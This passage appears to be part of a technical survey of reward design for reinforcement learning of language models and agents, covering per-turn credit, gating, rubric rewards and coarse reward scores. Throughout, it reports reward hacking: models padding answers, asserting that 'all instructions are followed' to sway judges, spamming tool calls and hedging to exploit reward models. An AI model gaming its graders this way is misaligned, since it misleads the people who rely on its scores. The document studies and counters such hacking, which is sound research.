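Robometer doesn't reliably recognize which drawer the instruction means, and this is a bigger problem here than partial credit. Converting its score to pass-fail would therefore not help. Robometer's developers also use it as a pass-fail detector, which declares success when the estimated probability exceeds 0.6. In related runs on the drawer task, this detector accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of true successes. From another starting policy, a dense reward based on the drawer's true position raised success by 13.3 points, and wrong-drawer failures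 fell slightly.

A designer can test for this before training. A person or simulator sorts a few hundred attempts by the starting policy into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This rule gave correct predictions in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube, and the rule predicted more wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

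The researchers also found a fix that works in simulation. Before scoring an attempt, the software moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting place and renders the images again. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this change, the drawer policy's success rate rose by 14.1 points, while its rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

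### Milestones and per-turn rewards

Software agents are often easier to score than robots, because a program can inspect the state they have changed. A milestone reward gives an agent credit for reaching a recognizable intermediate point. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a phone's screen. A language model writes the milestones, and a smaller text model checks whether the agent's steps resemble them closely enough. A step that reaches a milestone receives a weighted bonus on top of the usual rewards for outcome and format.

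*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids written milestones by rerunning the task's own acceptance checks after every turn. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and no other alarms. Suppose there are three checks: the new time is set, the Gym alarm is off and the Work alarm is off. One agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another reads the list, changes the time and turns off Gym, but forgets Work. An outcome-only reward gives both agents 0.

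ProCredit rewards each turn with half the change in the share of checks passed, so the second agent's three turns earn 0, 1/6 and 1/6. A turn's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards, so the three turns get credits of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Reading the list gets as much credit as changing the time, which is sensible if the agent needed the list to make the change. A pointless query at the end would get no credit. The algorithm combines this credit with a comparison of whole attempts, in which a finished task scores 1.5 and an unfinished one always scores less than 0.5, so the agent can't gain by completing only part of the task.

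To test whether timing matters, Ma and colleagues also trained a version that adds final progress to the attempt's score but doesn't credit individual turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks across simulated apps, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size and test apps | Outcome only | Plus final progress | Plus progress per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
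| 4B, familiar | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B, familiar | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35B, familiar | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| 4B, some new | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| 9B, some new | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| 35B, some new | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Adding final progress to the reward changed the results by −1.7 to +2.0 points, which could easily be chance. Crediting the turn where progress happened improved the results in all six rows. This fits Xu and colleagues' coding result, where most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from scoring intermediate versions of the code.

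But the gain is smaller when ProCredit is compared with better outcome-only algorithms. The outcome-only column uses plain GRPO, and Ma and colleagues also tested three other algorithms with outcome-only rewards. On familiar apps, ProCredit beat the best of the four outcome-only algorithms by 4.1 points with the smallest model and by only 0.2 points with the largest.

Details of the algorithm can also undo the benefit of progress rewards. GiGPO, which compares attempts that reach matching states, used the same progress rewards. The largest model trained with it completed only 57.0% of familiar-app tasks, 18 percentage points less than with outcome-only GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GiGPO's discount factor of 0.95, which shrinks a reward 30 turns away to about a fifth of its value. When they discounted ProCredit's per-turn credit, the agent took fewer turns and failed more of the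 hard tasks.

### When the agent keeps calling tools

Some tasks have no executable checks for intermediate work, so a judge has to score the turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers. One version received a score only for its final edit. Two others also received a judge's score for each turn, weighted at 0.5 relative to the outcome.

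At first, the judge's scores helped the agent use its tools better and look at the footage more. When their weight stayed at 0.5, the agent later reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. The scores for its turns kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its edits got worse, which is over-optimization. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 kept the early gains and prevented most of the damage.

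The benefit depended on the length of the task. On Fine Cut, the longest kind, the final scores were 0.201 with the outcome alone, 0.239 with the constant weight and 0.293 with the declining one. On the three shorter kinds, the constant weight did worse than the outcome alone, and the declining weight gained little or nothing. The Fine Cut test had only 26 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The outcome score gave partial credit in every version, so this experiment compares feedback during the task with feedback at the end, not partial credit with pass-fail.

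An agent can overuse its tools even if nobody rewards individual calls. Verma trained a search agent on F1, a measure of word overlap between its answer and the reference. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "the physicist Marie Curie", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. This gives useful partial credit to an answer that is right but wordy. But F1 ignores how the agent found the answer, so ten unnecessary searches don't lower the score. Verma reports that without rewards for behavior the agent spammed tool calls, and that training on F1 alone collapsed while training on a reward with several components did not. These are one practitioner's runs on a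 small budget, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tests a simple reward that discourages unnecessary tool calls. A correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each tool call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earns −1. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the average number of tool-call turns from 6.83 to 2.77, with comparable accuracy. A correct answer after 16 calls still earns 0.2, far more than a wrong one. The penalty applies only to correct answers. If it applied to wrong answers too, an agent could improve its reward on questions it usually gets wrong by giving up without searching.

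### Counting progress only when the answer is right

Gating means making part of the reward depend on a correct final answer. Designers mostly use it for bonuses. When a reward adds up several components, an agent can collect the easy ones and neglect the task. Verma's search agent did this with a five-component reward, and the remedy was to gate the reward on correctness.

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, give an explicit formula. Their model answers multiple-choice questions and doesn't use tools, but the same gate would work for an agent. Each question comes with a chain of linked facts that leads to the answer. The reward is

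R = R_correct + R_path

where R_correct is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. R_path depends mainly on how many of the chain's concepts the model mentions. It is capped at 0.8, and it is zero whenever the answer is wrong.

Without the gate, a wrong answer that mentioned every concept would earn −0.2 and one that mentioned none would earn −1. In a group with no correct answers, GRPO would then train the model to mention relevant terms. With the gate, both answers earn −1, so mentioning those terms doesn't raise a wrong answer's reward.

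But the gate also removes the signal that partial credit was supposed to provide. A gated bonus can improve how a model reaches correct answers, but it can't help the model find its first one. Stephen and Jha sample four answers per question, and when all four are wrong, none earns credit for progress. Their reward also penalizes very long responses, including wrong ones. When every answer is wrong, only that penalty can give the attempts different rewards. GRPO enlarges even a small difference, so the model may learn only to be brief from its hardest questions.

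In the alarm example, a gate would again give both agents 0. Ma and colleagues don't need one because their checks inspect the alarms themselves, so the agent earns credit for progress only by changing the right settings, and a finished task always outscores an unfinished one. There is more reason to use a gate when a judge or a video model estimates progress, because the agent may be able to raise the estimate without doing the work. The gate still needs a reliable final check. A gate based on Robometer's success detector would have let through most of the wrong-drawer failures.

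Zhao and colleagues compromise between partial credit and pass-fail rewards by lowering the weight on progress over the course of training. The agent gets credit for progress early on, when that signal is most useful, and later updates depend only on the finished work.

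## Rubrics: adding up credit across written criteria

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or an explanation is clear. For such tasks, developers often use a rubric reward, the weighted share of written criteria that a judge marks as met. Models trained this way give more complete answers, but the answers also tend to get longer and less accurate, because most criteria reward adding something and few penalize mistakes. A better judge solves only part of this problem. Models have also done better when the scoring kept easy criteria from making up for missing an important one.

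### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose someone writes that her 61-year-old father has had pressure in his chest for half an hour. The table shows a rubric with four criteria, one of them negative, and the credit two responses earn. The longer response describes related symptoms and suggests rest but never mentions emergency services. The shorter one says only to call an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Long response | Short response |
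|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services now | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Names related symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Suggests that he sit and rest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pressure passes | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The formula is

R = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|

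where w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that its description fits the response and 0 if not. A response earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the behavior. Each verdict is pass-fail, but the total is graded, and these four verdicts can produce 14 different rewards. The two responses tie, although only the short one contains the advice that matters most.

Under this formula, even an empty response earns 0.9 / 2.9, or 0.31, for not suggesting a wait. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, instead subtracts the weight of any negative criterion that applies and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives an empty response 0. The two scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, which GRPO's formula cancels. (It does matter if the designer also raises negative totals to 0.)

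This kind of reward comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, as do the weights in the example: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. In one test on HealthBench, a model trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. A model trained with a judge that compared each response with a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained with a judge that only rated each response scored 23.9%.

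The 35.9% came from a version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score, not from a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts, but most later work has used the sum, which is easier to inspect.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for adding up credit across criteria. Like other kinds of partial credit, a summed score can rank flawed responses early in training. Adding up many verdicts should also reduce noise, because a judge's independent mistakes partly cancel. But mistakes that the model learns to provoke don't cancel, because they all raise the reward.

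### Credit that better judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the rise in a model's rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (weak or strong). The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is commonly used because it is cheap, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses on the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

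Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the model gains 40 points of credit and all three members reject 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
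|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The weak judge's rates may partly reflect inconsistent grading. An inconsistent judge sometimes gives new credit by accident, even if the model has learned nothing, and these accidents make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. But accidents alone wouldn't keep raising the reward. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

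Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The exploitation that remained under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because some of the credit that the panel rejects may be deserved. In a separate comparison with human experts' verdicts, the strong judge was about as accurate as the individual panel members.

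Across the four runs there were 53,447 cases of new credit that the panel unanimously rejected. Another model sorted them into three types:

- **Partly met compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. Usually it asks for A and B and the response contains only one, as when a response lists warning signs but doesn't explain what to do about them.
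- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge gives credit for something that the response never states, or accepts a recommendation without the required reason for it.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related but different idea, or any statement on the right topic.

The proportions hardly changed between judges, subjects or stages of training, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. The first type is a hidden and overgenerous form of partial credit, because half the work earns full marks. Judges made this error even though the grading instructions said to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. A designer can split a two-part criterion into two separate ones, so that a response with half the content gets half the credit.

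In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested directly whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still marked 82.0% of those criteria as met, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini marked 69.8%. In one example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to come in for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but it still gets the credit.

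A model can also learn to tell the judge that its answer is good. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw early runs produce phrases such as "all instructions are followed". They stopped this by training a better judge and adding a criterion against such self-evaluation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a severe case in a model first trained to imitate answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubrics. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its responses contained phrases about meeting the requirements. When the same judge regraded those responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For a model that had instead learned from the teacher's feedback on its own answers, the score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

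Developers who can't afford a panel can still detect when training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers given only the question. This probability rises as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. On medical questions, the panel scored the untrained model at 0.25 without the rubric in its prompt and 0.75 with it. Training with the weak judge never raised the model's score above 0.38.

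### Complete answers that are worse overall

Even if the judge applies the rubric correctly, a higher score may not mean a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

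The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Each added claim can earn credit but can also be wrong, and the rubrics mostly count only the credit. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention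 than all the ways it could mislead.

The judges without rubrics had instructions to consider conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims, so to some extent the experiment compares one list of priorities with another. But few people would accept less accurate medical answers in exchange for more complete ones. The strong judge helped here too, cutting the loss in overall quality by more than half in both subjects. On HealthBench, where the physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. That fits the explanation, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training on rubrics with more penalties, and they ran each configuration only once.

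### Requiring every criterion or rewarding the share

The most direct test of a pass-fail rubric reward comes from He and colleagues, who trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One version got a reward of 1 for each response that met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Another got a reward equal to the fraction of criteria the response met, and a third got the average of those two rewards. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every criterion.

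| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All criteria | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Average of both | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Requiring every criterion gave the best average, but the results were uneven. The fractional reward was 8 points better on instructions from earlier turns, but on complex single requests it left the model 11 points worse than before training. The mixture's printed average can't be right, since its three scores average 52.8. The test also counts only perfect responses, so it exactly matches the reward that requires every criterion, but not the fractional one. That match is reasonable for instructions, because a user who asks for seven things usually wants all seven.

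He and colleagues suspect that the fractional reward is also noisier, since the judge may get individual criteria wrong. This contradicts the argument that errors average out. A single wrong verdict can also turn a full reward into zero under the strict rule, so noise alone seems unlikely to explain the strict rule's success.

The strict rule also works only with a short rubric. Their prompts have about 6 to 10 criteria on average. If a model meets each of seven criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all seven in 21% of its attempts. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined average about 26 criteria, and at the same rate a response would meet all of them about 0.3% of the time. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* therefore keeps partial credit as a design principle.

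A designer can also apply the strict rule to small groups of criteria. In the chest-pain example, one group could hold the emergency call and the warning against waiting, with a combined weight of 1.9, and another could hold the symptoms and the advice to rest, with a weight of 1.0. A response earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. The short response still gets 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, but the long one drops to 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. Under a sum, satisfying a criterion adds the same credit regardless of the rest of the response, whereas in a group the expected credit is proportional to the chance that the response also satisfies the other criteria. Satisfying an easy criterion therefore adds little expected credit when responses usually fail a difficult one in the same group.

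*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this idea while keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times with each reward. They then measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on). Appropriateness includes, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. A language model graded both.

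| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Strict groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Strict groups, rewritten with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit inside each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

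The weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Partial credit within each group worked equally well, and so did a single overall score, the method Gunjal and colleagues preferred in 2025, so the advantage doesn't come from pass-fail grading itself. In all these alternatives, no criterion earns credit by itself. Putting all the criteria in one strict group also worked, but about two thirds of the groups of attempts then had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

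The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it. With strict groups in the original wording, mentioning an item lowered the reward by 0.3. Any designer can run this check in an afternoon.

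The length of the answers was more a symptom of the problem than its cause. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. But when the response limit was halved, answers became 42% shorter and appropriateness was still only 27.1. Every version in the table trained by reinforcement learning scores well below the untrained model, because adding material to earn another group's credit still raises the reward. The training data can't be the cause, since a model that only imitated the dataset's sample responses reached 66.3.

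The result depends on the subject. In science, where a criterion may require an actual derivation, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, and so did rewriting them one by one. Doing both together recovered 7.5. In creative writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary sum, and the researchers don't know why. The way they applied the strict rule also has a weakness. The judge gives one verdict for a whole group, and judges tend to pass such compound criteria when a response meets only part of them. Collecting separate verdicts and multiplying them would avoid that but would require more grading.

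*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets it to zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two of them. The long chest-pain response would score zero, while the short one would keep its 0.66 and could still gain credit from the optional advice. The model has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, which is also true when progress rewards are given only if the answer is correct.

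### Changing the rubric

Other remedies still add up credit across criteria but try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the response loses credit. This process runs for at most seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, the original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, while the repaired rubric penalizes the error.

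The researchers checked how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt did so 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Both parts of the attack mattered. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model described possible defects but didn't write a bad response.

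Three models then trained on the different sets of rubrics, and the repaired rubrics produced the best results on 13 of 15 measures. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they raised the win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track reward hacking during these runs, so the evidence that repair prevents it is indirect. A model in training may also find weaknesses that the simulated attacks missed.

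In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead remove a random selection of criteria at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time. They score all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those attempts with each other. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

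| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the ordinary run lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the run with 50% dropout lost 16.4. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have a model about ten points better than the late dropout runs. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop or who needs to keep training for other reasons. Smaller models also benefited in most cases. Removing 60% of the rubric did slightly worse than removing nothing, presumably because too little remained.

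Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a medical score of 27.0 late in training. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that such weights concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to game. They ran each condition only once.

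The most elaborate approach is Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric, which changes both the grading and the rubric during training. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so deleting the required content removes the credit. Between stages of training, criteria that the model often fails gain weight, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. Another model rewrites vague criteria, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges.

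On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points with three models. It beat the best of the stronger training algorithms that used a fixed rubric by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each configuration had one run, so margins this small could be due to chance.

The final revised rubric helped little by itself. Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B model on it, and that model scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 for the full method. They suggest that the sequence of changes matters, because criteria that suit a model late in training may be wrong at the start.

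*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) controls that sequence by adding one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of responses on each criterion, and a response's reward depends on how often it wins. In short fiction, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. The model trained with the curriculum also kept improving beyond 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than a model's comparisons. But the method both replaces absolute scores with comparisons and introduces the criteria gradually, so the gap between 57.5% and 73.9% doesn't show how much either change contributed.

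## How many grades a judge should use

A developer can change how finely a judge scores without changing its criteria. The judge can give a continuous score such as 7.43, one of a few grades, or a pass or fail. Coarser scores have often made training harder to exploit, because many small differences in a continuous score are meaningless. But with only two grades, an auditor can miss changes in the model that a third grade would reveal. Three fixed grades are a sensible starting point, and the developer can decide separately how much reward the middle grade earns.

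### Unequal scores for equally good answers

A continuous score almost never produces a tie, even when answers are equally good. Several people won a title at Wimbledon in 2019, so "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues scored such answers with two popular reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026). The table shows four correct answers and the advantages GRPO's formula would give them if they formed one group.

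| Correct answer | Skywork V1 score | Advantage | ArmoRM score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | −1.3 | 0.93 | 0.084 | 1.65 |
| Barbora Strýcová | −1.7 | 0.86 | 0.048 | −0.16 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | −8.2 | −0.27 | 0.042 | −0.47 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | −15.4 | −1.52 | 0.031 | −1.02 |

A pass-fail check would give all four answers 1, so the group would contribute nothing to the update. With either reward model, training makes Djokovic more likely and Cabal less likely. ArmoRM's scores differ by only 0.053, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are just as large as with the other model.

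Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity. The differences aren't just noise, because a reward model that gives higher scores for famous names or a certain tone does so consistently, so the policy can learn to use them to raise its score.

Standard tests of reward models mostly miss the problem because they check only whether the better of two responses gets the higher score. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure discriminative ability, the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than some tolerance, and specificity, the chance that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other.

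A reward model can be perfect on the standard test and still have poor specificity. Suppose bad answers score from −5 to 5 and good ones from 5 to 15, with all scores in each range equally likely. Every good answer scores higher than every bad one. But with a tolerance of 1 point, a tenth of the distance between the two averages, the scores of two good answers still differ in 81% of pairs, because the chance is (1 − 0.1)². A cutoff at 5 removes all these false differences and keeps all the true ones. A cutoff at 10 would be much worse, because it would fail half of the good answers.

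### Grouping scores that are too close to call

In practice, the designer doesn't know where the good answers begin. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the boundaries separately for each prompt, based on how uncertain the reward model's scores are. They measure this with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, scoring each response four more times and switching off a random 2% of the values inside the network each time. A score that changes a lot between passes is uncertain.

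The method uses these spreads to calculate the probability that two responses' scores are really within a set distance of each other. It puts responses in the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. It then gives the groups whole-number rewards in order of their average scores. For Skywork V1, the distance is 10 points and the required probability is 80%.

Suppose each of the four Wimbledon scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, so the probability that they are within 10 points is about 86%, and they can share a group. Djokovic and Cabal are 14.1 points apart, which lowers the probability to about 7%. The method therefore gives the first three answers the same reward and Cabal a lower one. GRPO turns this into an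 advantage of −1.73 for Cabal, slightly worse than before. Grouping removes small false differences, but it can't correct a large mistake by the reward model.

On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, grouping made reward models better at recognizing ties. The table gives percentages for two reward models, Skywork V1 and GRM, and also shows the effect of splitting each prompt's responses at the median score.

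| Reward model | Scores used | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Continuous | 99.2 | 42.4 |
| Skywork V1 | Split at the median | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Skywork V1 | Grouped | 97.4 | 52.5 |
| GRM | Continuous | 97.0 | 41.4 |
| GRM | Split at the median | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| GRM | Grouped | 82.6 | 78.5 |

The median split does badly because it always passes about half of the responses, however many are right. Grouping also lowers scores on a stricter test, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. Skywork V1 dropped from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%.

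Viswanathan and colleagues compared continuous and grouped scores in training, using a reward model with a known flaw. Most of the reward model's training pairs favored the response that followed an instruction correctly, but 10% or 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly" over confident language. When 20% of the pairs favored hedging, a policy trained on the continuous score first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. One test prompt was a riddle about something easy to get into and hard to get out of. By step 112, the policy trained on the continuous score had attached "possibly" to nearly every part of its answer. The policy trained on grouped scores had settled on "I am a Casino" by step 64 and kept that answer.

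Limiting extreme scores was a less reliable remedy. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs favored hedging, but failed badly when 20% did.

A second experiment used four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, without any answer checks. The table shows accuracy on MATH, averaged over three runs, with a weak or a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Before training, the model scored 47.2.

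| Reward model | Weak penalty, continuous | Weak penalty, grouped | Strong penalty, continuous | Strong penalty, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The large gains from grouping come from limiting damage. GRM and ArmoRM made the model much worse under the weak penalty. Grouping recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored below its starting score. For GRM, the strong penalty alone helped more than grouping did.

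Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, which include two other benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues count no significant losses in the other 14, but those include the 18-point drop with Skywork V2. One of the three runs in that comparison collapsed, which made the results vary too much for the drop to count as significant. They tested only one policy model and only GRPO, and they warn that coarser rewards could slow learning. Grouping also added about 15% to the training time.

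### Why rounding delays hacking without stopping it

Rounding works best when the responses fall into separate levels of quality. Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 100, and padding adds 2 points to any response. If the responses bunch around 30 and 80, padding doesn't raise the reward when the cutoff is 60. But if they spread evenly over the scale, padding lifts 2% of them over the cutoff. The average gain is 0.02 of the full reward, the same as without rounding.

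Coarser rewards also gave partial protection in experiments on empathetic conversation. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot using WorldPM, a reward model that gives each response a continuous score. The chatbot learned to hack the reward by writing ever longer responses, whatever their quality. This began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was WorldPM's estimated probability that the response beat a reference answer. Reducing that probability to a yes-or-no verdict delayed the hacking further and gave better results. WorldPM had picked the better response in 98% of test pairs, so the hacking could not have been predicted from its accuracy.

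A continuous reward can also resist hacking if it levels off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract a reference response's score from the policy's score and pass the difference d through a sigmoid:

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

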